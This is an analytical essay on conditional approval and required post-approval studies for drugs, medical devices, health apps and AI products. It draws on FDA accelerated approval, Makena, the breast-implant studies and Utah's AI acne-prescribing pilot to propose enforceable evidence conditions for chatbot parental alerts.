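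NICE keeps making new conditional recommendations, and each one adds a study that somebody has to chase. Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using*, found that it had recommended 41 products on these terms in the year to June 2026. But according to *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, 10 of 16 NICE recommendations on AI restricted it to research.

Some products leave the market before their evidence is due. Pharmaphorum's *Digital depression, anxiety therapies backed for NHS use* reported that NICE recommended three digital therapies for adults with depression in 2023. NICE removed one in February 2024 because the company had stopped trading, and another in January 2025 because it was no longer available in the UK. Other developers have probably lost the chance to learn from patients' experience with those two products.

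NICE can also relax its evidence requirements. DERM is an AI system that examines images of suspicious moles and can discharge some patients without a dermatologist seeing them. NICE's committee first wanted more research before the health service used DERM, but later settled on what NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* calls a "use and learn" approach. The missing evidence included a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists who assess images remotely. In March 2026, according to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE moved this comparison from the evidence it considers essential to the evidence it would find helpful. NICE may have had good reason to do this. It will review its advice if new evidence seems likely to change it, but it has set no date for doing so, which gives a company that is happy with its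 current recommendation little reason to produce the missing evidence quickly.

### The charge of rationing

Drug companies, device makers and patient groups often object that conditional payment is disguised rationing. They objected most loudly over the Alzheimer's antibodies. The Alzheimer's Association, a charity that gets a small part of its income from drug companies, campaigned against Medicare's condition alongside the industry's trade groups and many members of Congress. They argued that the FDA had already judged these drugs safe and effective, and that Medicare should not judge them again. They also pointed out that trials tend to take place at large city hospitals, so rural patients would miss out.

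The companies making this argument would earn more without a condition, but that doesn't make it wrong. A drug may be able to help a patient with early Alzheimer's disease for only a year or two, so for that patient a slow study has the same effect as a refusal.

CMS replies that its scheme generally expands access. By law, Medicare can pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", with an exception for research, so a treatment without enough evidence would otherwise get no national coverage. The agency also promises not to impose a condition when the evidence supports wider coverage. Health payers in general can also answer that their budgets are limited. Lovell and colleagues note that when England's health service adopts something that isn't worth its cost, other patients lose care they would have had.

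Whether CMS is right depends on whether there is a study that patients can join. The condition on defibrillators gave many people a device that Medicare hadn't covered for them before, but patients got nothing from the condition on oxygen for ten years. The strictest condition, on emphysema surgery, probably saved lives by keeping high-risk patients away from surgeons who were sure they could help. Nobody knew beforehand which patients were at high risk, which is a good argument for running the trial quickly.

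In Germany, insurers want to end conditional payment because they think it admits too many apps without a proven benefit. GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing and pay only for apps with proven benefit. So does the AOK, the country's second-largest group of public insurers, according to AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). BVMed, which represents medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and blames some of the trouble on unclear or very demanding requirements. Both sides have money at stake. Without provisional listing, many of the 34 apps that went on to prove their benefit would have reached patients later, and some might never have found the money for a trial.

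For AI, the objection would apply mainly to conditions that restrict a product to people in a trial. A study of parental alerts, by contrast, would only have to withhold them from a small comparison group.

### What the better schemes had in common

Zeitler and colleagues found no clear pattern in what distinguished the conditions Medicare had retired from those it had revoked. Six cases were probably too few to show one. The wider record is still small, but some differences between the schemes are large enough to take seriously.

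A fixed deadline seems to matter a great deal, especially when missing it ends the coverage. The German regulator has to act if a manufacturer produces no evidence, so delay hurts the manufacturer. Under Medicare's scheme, delay usually changed nothing. Manufacturers whose devices already had conditional coverage continued to sell them, and patients who needed a treatment nobody was studying still went without it.

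The studies that settled their questions also had a proper comparison group. The emphysema, sarcoma and back pain trials all compared randomly assigned groups, and their results were hard to dispute. The multiple sclerosis scheme followed thousands of people for ten years and cost far more than many trials, but critics could still dispute which Canadians its patients should be compared with.

Someone must also have enough reason to run the study. The defibrillator makers did, because they stood to gain a large market. Nobody had a similar reason to study oxygen, so a public body would have had to pay. Parental alerts are probably more like oxygen, since developers can't sell them separately and may not like the result.

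Finally, the payer needs to be able to carry out its threat. This was easier with olaratumab, which had clearly failed, than with the Pompe drug, which helped some patients at a very high price. It is also easier if the payer hasn't handed over the money yet. German insurers could have avoided much of their loss by paying a low price during testing and paying more later for apps that passed, instead of paying a high price upfront and trying to recover the money from bankrupt companies.

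A public body cannot withhold payment for a free chatbot. If it wanted evidence about parental alerts, it would have to make permission to offer the chatbot conditional on the study, as drug and device regulators do.

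## How required studies after approval have worked for drugs and devices

For more than 30 years, regulators have let companies sell some drugs on the condition that they do further research. Most companies finish the research, but often late, and regulators have been slow to act when a drug fails its trial or the trial never happens.

### From a surrogate outcome to full approval

The best-documented scheme is accelerated approval in the United States. To qualify, a drug has to seem meaningfully better than existing treatments for a serious disease, and the FDA has to consider its effect on a surrogate outcome "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In 2009, for example, the FDA approved pralatrexate (sold as Folotyn) for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare and aggressive blood cancer, because it had shrunk tumours in about a quarter of patients.

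At approval, the FDA and the company agree on a confirmatory trial and on dates for its main steps. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) explains that the FDA puts these dates in the approval letter and reports progress on its website. The company can ask for more time, for example if recruitment is slow. The FDA doesn't routinely publish the new dates, so outsiders often can't tell the current deadline.

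When the final report arrives, the FDA decides whether the trial confirmed a benefit. If it did, the drug gets full approval. If it didn't, or if the company has delayed unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, or only the unconfirmed use if the drug has others. The FDA can also force a withdrawal, but this took so long that Congress changed the procedure in 2022. FDA cancer officials call an approval "dangling" if the trial didn't confirm a benefit but the drug is still on sale, and "delinquent" if the trial has missed even its revised deadlines.

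The final report on pralatrexate was due in June 2017. A new company acquired the drug in 2019 and told FDA advisers in 2023 that it expected to finish the trial in 2030, 21 years after approval.

### How often the trials are late

Pralatrexate is an extreme case, but missed deadlines are common. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined accelerated approvals for 140 drug uses between 2012 and mid-2021. The FDA had required 177 trials and typically allowed three and a half years for each. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late.

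The right denominator is the 100 trials that were due, because companies still had time to finish the other 77. Dividing 54 by all 177 would give 31% and make the record look much better than it was. Companies had already reported delays in 14 of those 77.

Companies had finished 27 of the 54 late trials, typically a year after the deadline, and had given up the approval in three cases. The other 24 were still unfinished, typically 1.8 years past the deadline. Of the 84 cancer trials, 39 were late, compared with 15 of the 16 trials for other diseases. But 13 of those 15 were for blood disorders, so they are weak evidence about other fields.

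*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers all 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 (34%) had missed at least one original completion date. Four approvals had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. The 34% is lower than the 54% that Deshmukh and colleagues found, mainly because the inspector general did not count trials that had finished late.

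Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes) spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work well, but neither programme had the trial results needed to tell which.

The FDA's *Ongoing*, a public list of unconfirmed cancer approvals, had 56 entries after an update in May 2026. By the end of that month, 18 had passed their original deadlines. Some of the companies behind those 18 may have sent in results that the FDA was still reviewing.

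### Confirmed, pending and withdrawn approvals

A late trial can still confirm a drug's benefit. Three counts based on FDA records track the outcomes of accelerated approvals so far. One is by Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen. Another, *Data-Driven Insights*, is by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports accelerated approval. The latest, Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), was made for a consultancy and leaves out vaccines and gene and cell therapies.

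| Count | Approvals | Confirmed | Pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues, to December 2021 | 278 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Friends of Cancer Research, to December 2024 | 344 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Ronnebaum, to December 2025 | 291 | 60% | 26% | 14% |

The withdrawal rate looks low when it includes approvals that have not yet reached an outcome. About 19% of the approvals in Ronnebaum's count that had reached an outcome were withdrawn. For cancer drugs approved by 2022, the figure was 23%, according to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*.

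Ronnebaum found published reasons for 37 withdrawals. In 20, the trial hadn't confirmed a benefit, and in another ten, nobody had run a trial. Six involved safety concerns. A drug can do serious harm before anyone notices. Pfizer withdrew the sickle cell drug Oxbryta from the world market in 2024, five years after its approval, because data suggested that patients taking it had more painful crises and died more often (BioSpace, *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong*).

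Drugs don't always lose their approval when a required trial fails to confirm a benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 86 trials that the FDA required for non-cancer drugs between 1992 and 2018. Companies met 80% of the requirements. Nine trials, involving eight drug uses, failed to confirm a benefit. Only one of the eight uses lost its approval because of the failure, and that took more than 11 years. The FDA granted full approval to three others because a different trial had shown that the drug worked.

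Confirmation seems to be getting faster. Ronnebaum reports that the median time to full approval fell from 46 months for drugs approved up to 2014 to 34 months for those approved since. Part of this drop occurs because the recent figure excludes drugs whose trials are still pending. A drug approved in 2022, for example, counts only if its trial took less than about four years.

The inspector general also looked at whether the FDA should have granted some of these approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025) reviewed 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. Pharmacy Times (2025) identifies them as aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease and hydroxyprogesterone caproate for preventing premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. For two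 of them, it had considered analyses that the drugs' makers hadn't planned in advance.

Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed. The inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when its internal council on accelerated approval must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented in May 2026. Still, 21 of the 24 drugs raised no such concerns, so aducanumab doesn't seem typical of the scheme.

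### Other required drug studies

The FDA also requires studies of drugs that already have full approval, usually to look for side effects or find a better dose. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) covers 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them. Another 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% hadn't started.

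FDA officials disputed this (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). They objected that the 20% included studies that had started and later stopped, and some that the agency had released companies from doing. They also said the analysis mixed legal requirements with written promises. By their own count, 88% of requirements were on schedule.

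The objection about cancelled studies is fair, since a study can become pointless when treatment changes. But the 88% covers requirements of all ages, including many that weren't due for years and so counted as on schedule even if the FDA had only just ordered them. The figure from Woloshin and colleagues is more useful for judging whether an answer will arrive within five or six years.

The requirements seem to produce research that companies wouldn't otherwise do. When the FDA approves a drug without requiring further studies, companies often test it for other diseases, where a good result could bring new customers. They rarely run another trial for the original disease, according to *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019).

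### Devices and the breast-implant studies

The record for medical devices is harder to interpret. *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers two kinds of study, one of which the FDA orders as a condition of approving a device. The FDA had ordered 313 studies of this kind since 2007. By February 2015, manufacturers had completed 62, and 225 were still running, 43 of which the FDA considered delayed. The other 26 were inactive.

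The FDA had also ordered 392 studies of devices under a separate power, mostly after safety concerns about devices already on sale, such as metal hip implants and surgical mesh. Manufacturers had completed eight and were still running 40. The other 344 were inactive. Of those, 108 had been combined with other studies, which is sensible, but many of the rest ended because the device was no longer on sale. Some manufacturers may have dropped a product to avoid paying to study it. Withdrawing a bad device protects future patients, but ending the study leaves people who already have the device with less evidence about what to expect.

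A study that counts as "ongoing" may still be producing little evidence. In 2006, after years of worry about the safety of silicone breast implants, the FDA approved implants from Allergan and Mentor and required each company to follow more than 40,000 women for ten years, partly to find rare harms. By 2011 Allergan had two-year data for 60% of its participants, and Mentor had three-year data for only 21%, according to FDA's *Update on the Safety of Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implants* (2011). FDA officials said such studies should aim for 85% (Medical Xpress (2011)).

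Losing that many participants makes a large study much less able to rule out rare harms. If none of 40,000 women has a particular harm, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1 in 13,000. If only 21% of them, or 8,400 women, remain in the study and none has the harm, the limit rises to about 1 in 2,800. This calculation also assumes that the missing women resemble those who remained, but women with problems may have gone to a different surgeon.

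Doctors noticed one rare harm, a cancer of the immune system called anaplastic large cell lymphoma, through individual case reports rather than the two large studies. Allergan recalled its textured implants worldwide in 2019 because of the cancer.

The same year, the FDA sent warning letters to Mentor and another manufacturer, Sientra, over studies of implants approved more recently. Sientra had kept track of 61% of its participants. Mentor had recruited too few women, lost touch with too many and submitted inconsistent data, though the FDA acknowledged that it had earlier rated the study's progress as adequate. Allergan got a letter in 2020. Mentor's case closed in 2023, but the FDA's *Breast Implant Postmarket Safety Information*, updated in or after late 2024, gives no closing date for Sientra's or Allergan's.

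### Conditional approval in Europe and China

The European Union has granted conditional approvals since 2006. Each lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years and counted 30 such approvals. Eleven had become full approvals, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The agency hadn't needed to revoke any.

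Europe's conditional approvals must be renewed every year, which gives regulators a regular chance to end them if they are willing to. This can happen quickly. The sarcoma drug olaratumab lost its licence within months of a failed trial. Ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, took much longer. It got conditional approval in 2014, and two later trials missed their main goals. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal in 2023, but the manufacturer appealed and families campaigned to keep the drug. The European Commission ended the approval in March 2025.

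China appears to move drugs from conditional to full approval faster than the United States. For cancer drugs first approved on trials without a control group, this took an average of 2.3 years in China and 3.8 years in the United States, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. But China's scheme is newer, so its slowest drugs may not have reached full approval yet.

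### Why the studies come late or never finish

Once a drug is on sale, its maker can profit by delaying the required trial. The drugs with overdue trials in the inspector general's 2022 report brought in an average of about $250 million each per year from Medicare and Medicaid alone. If a trial has a one in four chance of ending such a drug's sales, delaying the result by a year is worth about $60 million in expected revenue. A few popular drugs probably account for much of that average. A successful trial can also increase sales, but a company that doubts its drug works has little reason to finish the trial quickly.

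The best evidence for this cause comes from comparing when trials start. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer approvals that became permanent. Full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of the gap reflects the head start, and companies that start early may also be better organised or more confident in their drugs. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's top cancer official, said in 2023 that some small companies wait for a drug's sales to pay for its trial, and called this "unacceptable" (Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*).

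Recruiting patients is also harder once they can get the drug without joining a trial. FDA officials told the GAO that limited enrolment was a key reason for delays in device studies, and Friends of Cancer Research reports the same problem with drugs, especially for rare diseases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes largely from companies and officials, who would rather blame recruitment than themselves, but the explanation is plausible. The FDA's list shows one way around the problem. The lung cancer drug Hyrnuo is approved for people who have already had another treatment, while its confirmatory trial enrols people who haven't, and who can't yet get the drug as easily. However, the trial's result may not apply to the people already taking the drug.

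Standard treatment can also change during a trial. If a better drug becomes available, doctors may no longer think it right to give patients the old comparison treatment. BioPharma Dive reported that the inspector general named changes in standard care and in drug ownership among the main reasons for delay. Neither change is necessarily the company's fault, but both become more likely the longer a trial takes.

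A required trial can finish on time and still not show whether an approved treatment works, if it tests the wrong thing. The FDA approved lurbinectedin, a lung cancer drug, in 2020 and suggested that the company confirm its benefit with a trial that was already under way. That trial combined a lower dose of lurbinectedin with another drug and found no improvement in survival. Because it hadn't tested the treatment as approved, the result didn't settle whether that treatment worked. The approval was still unconfirmed in 2026, although a later trial had shown a benefit from a different combination.

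Sometimes sales begin before the FDA and the manufacturer have agreed on the question a study should answer. For devices approved between 2005 and 2011, they often had no agreed study plan at approval and typically took another six months to agree on one. Other requirements are clear but too weak. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* reports that for 23 of 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. FDA officials have argued that survival is often impractical to measure (Mezher, 2018, in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*), and they may be right in some cases. There doesn't seem to be a study of whether vaguer requirements take longer to complete, so the evidence for this cause is mainly examples.

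Regulators have also had trouble keeping track of required studies. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Problems continue with FDA postmarketing review processes* (2016) reports that the GAO concluded the FDA lacked reliable, accessible data on required drug studies. The data the agency does have can also mislead, as Mentor's "adequate" study shows. An official who checks only whether a company has submitted its yearly report may not notice that most of the participants are no longer in the study.

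Finally, companies have faced little risk of punishment. By 2017, the FDA had never used the power Congress gave it ten years earlier to fine companies over required drug studies. A search by Mezher found one warning letter since 2012. It's hard to prove that fines would have helped, because there are no fined companies to compare with the others. But the FDA's requests do influence companies. Ronnebaum found that 92% of withdrawals followed a request that the manufacturer accepted voluntarily. The main problem seems to be how long the FDA waits before asking. Pazdur has defended keeping some drugs on sale after a failed trial, but has also said that the FDA should explain such decisions better (Citeline's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*).

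### The case for accelerated approval

Patients also die waiting for complete evidence. Accelerated approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years earlier than ordinary approval would have, according to research that Tibau and colleagues cite. One was imatinib, approved in 2001, which turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a usually fatal cancer into one that most patients can live with for decades. Many of those patients would have died if a rule had made everyone wait for a finished trial.

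*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Medicare patients gained 76,000 years of life from cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients took these drugs before full approval or withdrawal, gaining about five months each on average. About 80% of the patients took drugs for uses that later won full approval.

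Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the years of life gained. Only 45% of patients took a drug for a use in which it had been shown to extend life, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Naci and colleagues counted only survival, so their analysis would show no benefit from a drug that relieved symptoms without extending life.

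Many delays also have innocent explanations. Beakes-Read and colleagues examined 30 approvals that had been pending for longer than usual. They considered 22 on time, but 12 of those were on time only because the FDA had agreed to later dates. The FDA agreed to three of the 12 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and to four others because patients' cancers had got worse more slowly than expected, so researchers had to wait longer for enough events to analyse.

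More effective drugs also tend to receive full approval sooner. Tibau and colleagues found that full approval took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival, and 3.7 years when it didn't. Companies may move faster when they expect good results, and a trial of a very effective drug needs less time to produce a clear result. A long delay is therefore a modest sign that a drug may not work well, and patients often wait longest for evidence about the drugs they most need to know about.

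This defence is much stronger against people who want to abolish early approval than against those who want companies to finish their trials. It doesn't justify letting trials run late, since patients would have had imatinib just as early if the FDA had been stricter about deadlines for every other drug.

### Which causes would affect an AI developer

AI developers would probably be even slower than drug companies to finish required studies. A drug company has some reason to want a good result, because doctors may prescribe a proven drug more often. A chatbot's revenue doesn't depend on its parental alerts, so its developer would lose nothing by delaying a study of them if it could keep offering the chatbot in the meantime.

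Recruitment should be easier, since a developer can start a random rollout on the day it releases the alerts. But researchers would still have to find out what happened to the teenagers, so they could lose participants as the breast-implant studies did.

In the earlier example, a study has about 350 teenagers in crisis in each group, and alerts cut the share who get no help within a week from 40% to 30%. If 80% of families respond when the teenager got help, but only 40% respond when the teenager didn't, the researchers will see no-help rates of about 25% and 18%. Both groups would look much safer than they are, and the apparent benefit would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 7. The study would also get only about 230 responses per group, when it would need about 480 to detect a difference that small reliably. A regulator should therefore require a minimum follow-up rate as well as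 a minimum number of participants.

Model updates closely resemble changes in treatment, but a drug company usually can't control when a rival releases a better drug, while an AI developer decides when to replace its own model. The developer could use each replacement as a reason to restart the study, and the three and a half years that the FDA typically allows would be long enough for this to happen several times.

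Vague questions would be at least as tempting. A developer told to "monitor the effectiveness" of its alerts could report how many it sent, a number it already tracks, without contacting any families to find out whether the alerts helped.

Studies of AI safety measures could be easier to track than studies in medicine. A regulator with direct access to the developer's automatic records of alerts wouldn't have to wait for a yearly report to discover that a study had stalled. Without that access, it would depend on the developer's account of the study's progress, as the FDA did with Mentor.

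Penalties may be the hardest part. Regulators hesitate to withdraw a drug from a few thousand patients, even after a failed trial. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest chatbots, many of them for work or school, and few would see why they should lose access because a study of parental alerts was late. A developer would know this, so threatening to shut down the whole product might not make it finish the study sooner.

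## Writing a condition that leads to a decision

A regulator whose only option is to shut down a whole chatbot will rarely use it. It needs smaller consequences, and it should settle them before launch, while the developer still wants its permission. An enforceable condition has nine parts, and leaving out almost any one of them has caused trouble in health schemes.

| Part | What tends to happen without it |
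|---|---|
| The question | Nobody proposes a study, as with oxygen for cluster headaches |
| The outcome and the size of effect that counts as success | The company reports something easy, such as the number of alerts it sent |
| A protocol registered in advance | Researchers change the comparison after a bad result, as in the British multiple sclerosis scheme |
| Data access | The regulator learns too late that participants have disappeared, as with breast implants |
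| Milestones | The study starts long after sales do |
| Publication | Mostly good results appear, as with antidepressants |
| A default at the deadline | Nothing changes, as with most of Medicare's conditions |
| A penalty | Delay costs the company nothing |
| A named decision-maker | Everyone waits for someone else to act |

### The question and what counts as success

A usable study question specifies the people, the measure, the comparison, the outcome and the period. "Do parental alerts work?" is too vague for a study to answer. A usable version is "Among 13- to 17-year-olds in crisis, does alerting a parent reduce the share who get no help from another person within a week, compared with only showing the teenager a helpline?"

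The condition also needs a numerical threshold for success, because otherwise a developer with millions of users could pass by finding a tiny improvement. It needs one for failure too, so that the developer can't answer every disappointing result by asking for another study.

A regulator can get more studies finished on time by asking for less, so on-time completion alone doesn't show that such a scheme works. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes research by Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor, and a colleague on the wording of the FDA's requirements for cancer drugs. Companies were more likely to finish on time when the wording let them measure something other than survival or the time before a cancer gets worse. Leniency would make sense for rare diseases, where patients are hard to recruit, but Parikh thought the FDA's choices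 looked "a bit random".

Researchers should register the protocol publicly before the first person enrols. It should specify the groups, the main outcome, the analysis and how missing answers will be handled. If researchers can choose among 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, an alert with no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

They also need direct access to the developer's records, including each user's group and model version, and when the software sent an alert or would have sent one. A monthly summary from the developer isn't enough.

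### Starting the study before the launch

In December 2022, the US Congress let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, or to start it within a set time afterwards. The FDA must also set the trial's terms, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial under way only once it had begun enrolling patients.

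There is good evidence that confirmatory trials finish sooner when they start early. In Tibau and colleagues' study, full approval came about twice as fast when the trial was already running at accelerated approval, and the gap was just as large when they included drugs that later lost approval (3.0 years versus 6.0). Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA cancer data with averages of 3 years when a trial was underway and 4.9 when it wasn't. A 2018 analysis of 93 cancer approvals found medians of 3.1 and 5.5 years. These analyses cover many of the same drugs, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

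Forcing a reluctant company to start its trial early might not save the full two or three years. Precision Medicine Online reports that trials begun after approval typically took 18.5 months to start, and an early start is sure to remove only that wait. A company could also enrol one patient to satisfy the rule and then slow down, so a condition needs enrolment targets as well as a start date.

A missed target may also point to a problem with the product. Tibau and colleagues call delay a "cautionary signal". Drugs carrying the FDA's most serious safety warning took 4.6 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.9 for the others. Drugs that had shown little benefit in their first trials took 3.8 years, compared with 2.4. The researchers looked at each factor separately, so some other difference, such as the kind of cancer, may explain part of these gaps. They also left out 34 approvals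 that were still pending. Delay is therefore a good reason to inspect a study but only weak evidence that the product doesn't work. If a developer has enrolled half as many families as planned by the third month, the regulator should send someone to find out why.

### Publishing the result

A published result can change what people do before a regulator acts. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a study by Catherine Hwang and colleagues of four uses of cancer drugs that failed their confirmatory trials. Doctors could have kept prescribing the drugs for these uses, because they stayed on sale for other diseases, but use fell after the negative results. Monthly use of idelalisib for a type of lymphoma rose by 52 per million patients before the results and fell by 63 per million after them. Formal withdrawal took between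 1 and 47 months.

The study was small and covered only patients with commercial insurance. Some insurers may have stopped paying, in which case doctors weren't responding to the evidence alone. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of a doctor who reads the research and chooses for them. Schools and some parents might respond to a bad result, but most teenagers probably wouldn't. Publication is still worth requiring because it costs little.

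The regulator should publish its own analysis too. When researchers questioned the surrogate outcome used for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, FDA officials replied that they had relied on evidence beyond the published reviews, including internal analyses. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, asked the agency to release those analyses because outsiders could not otherwise check its reasoning.

### Makena and the cost of withdrawal

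Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the trial that led to its accelerated approval in 2011, 36% of women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and required a second trial to confirm the benefit.

That trial was already enrolling when the FDA approved the drug, but it took until 2018 to finish. American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to risk a placebo, and about three-quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine. The results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common with the drug (11.0%) and the placebo (11.5%), and babies in the drug group were no healthier than those in the placebo group.

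The FDA's advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal that October. The agency proposed it a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which was held in October 2022 (MDedge, *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*). The official who ran the hearing delivered her findings in January 2023 (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew approval on April 6, 2023, two and a half years after the agency proposed it (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Eight generic approvals ended the same day (FDA, 2023).

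For four years after the second trial failed, doctors could keep giving pregnant women weekly injections that probably did nothing. The manufacturer, Covis, had a serious argument that the drug might still help women at high risk of early birth, many of them Black Americans, because the women in the second trial had a much lower risk than those in the first. It was also the only approved treatment for preventing early birth, as Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA officially withdraws approval of Makena* (2023) points out. But nobody had shown that it helped women at high risk.

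Even then, the drug didn't disappear at once. American Regent, which made a generic version, stopped shipping immediately but warned that clinics and pharmacies might still have stock (*Product Information Bulletin*, 2023). By contrast, a developer could switch off a chatbot feature everywhere within a day, so for AI nearly all of the delay would come from deciding to do so.

The 2022 law shortens the procedure by replacing a full hearing with written notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a chance for the company to appeal in writing. But an FDA official still has to start the process, and Makena stayed on sale until that happened. A condition avoids this problem if permission expires automatically unless the developer persuades the regulator to renew it.

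### Expiry, deposits, falling prices and caps

Finishing a required study earns a drug company little. Parikh and colleagues found that use of cancer drugs rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only 1 point after full approval. The condition therefore has to make delaying the study expensive.

| Method | How it would work for a chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
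| Automatic expiry | Permission for the full teenage version ends at the deadline | The regulator may give in, or a court may suspend the expiry |
| Money in escrow | The developer leaves a deposit with a third party and loses part of it for each month of delay | A rich company may treat the loss as a fee |
| Falling prices | A school system pays less each month until the evidence arrives | It has no effect on a free product |
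| A cap on new users | The developer can't open new accounts for teenagers | Teenagers may lie about their age or go elsewhere |

Expiry has the best record, as Germany's health apps show, but it depends on the regulator's willingness to enforce it. Suppose limits on the teenage version would cost a developer $40 million a year, or about $3.3 million a month, and the developer expects a 50% chance of a bad result. Each month of delay then saves it about $1.7 million on average. If missing the deadline brings the same limits, each month of delay costs $3.3 million multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes them. So the developer gains by waiting whenever it thinks enforcement is less likely than a bad result. A developer that privately expects to fail would delay even under a fairly strict regulator.

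A deposit makes this gamble less attractive because the money has already left the developer's account. If the developer loses $4 million for each month of delay, waiting doesn't pay even if the developer is certain to fail. The third party should return the deposit for any valid result, good or bad, or the developer will have a new reason to bias the study. The regulator can use any forfeited money to finish the research.

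Tibau and colleagues suggest tying insurers' payments to the FDA's study deadlines, which is the idea behind falling prices. Tying payments to deadlines could work for AI sold to schools or hospitals.

Caps are mild because nobody loses an account and the pressure builds slowly, so a regulator is more likely to use them. About a fifth of teenage users, defined here as those aged 13 to 17, turn 18 each year, and a developer that can't replace them loses roughly that share. The best combination is probably a cap that starts automatically on the deadline, a deposit that shrinks every month, and stricter limits a few months later.

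### Utah's staged permission

Utah already gives AI companies temporary, conditional permission. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes topical treatments for mild or moderate acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For about the next 500, the AI prescribes first and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

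These accounts of the pilot describe the stages only by patient numbers, as does Nolla's chief medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But under Utah's general rules for such pilots, set out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to publish the date of each move to a new stage and the performance that triggered it. It also expects them to report how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often two human reviewers disagree with each other. Nolla's contract requires it to follow the safety protocol in its own proposal, so any required score would probably be in that protocol. Nolla's first public report, due around January 2027, should make it clearer whether a score is required.

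The number of patients matters less than what the state requires of them. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they agree on 96 of the first 100 Utah patients, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%. If none of the 100 comes to serious harm, by the rule of three the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 100. Agreement between a doctor and an AI is also a surrogate outcome. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients' skin improves more than it would have with an ordinary appointment or a cream from the pharmacy.

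Several terms of the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are worth copying. Permission lasts 12 months, Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and auditors vetted by the state can get anonymised patient data. A less promising term requires both the company and the state to sign any change to the proposal, so Nolla could refuse to let Utah tighten a stage.

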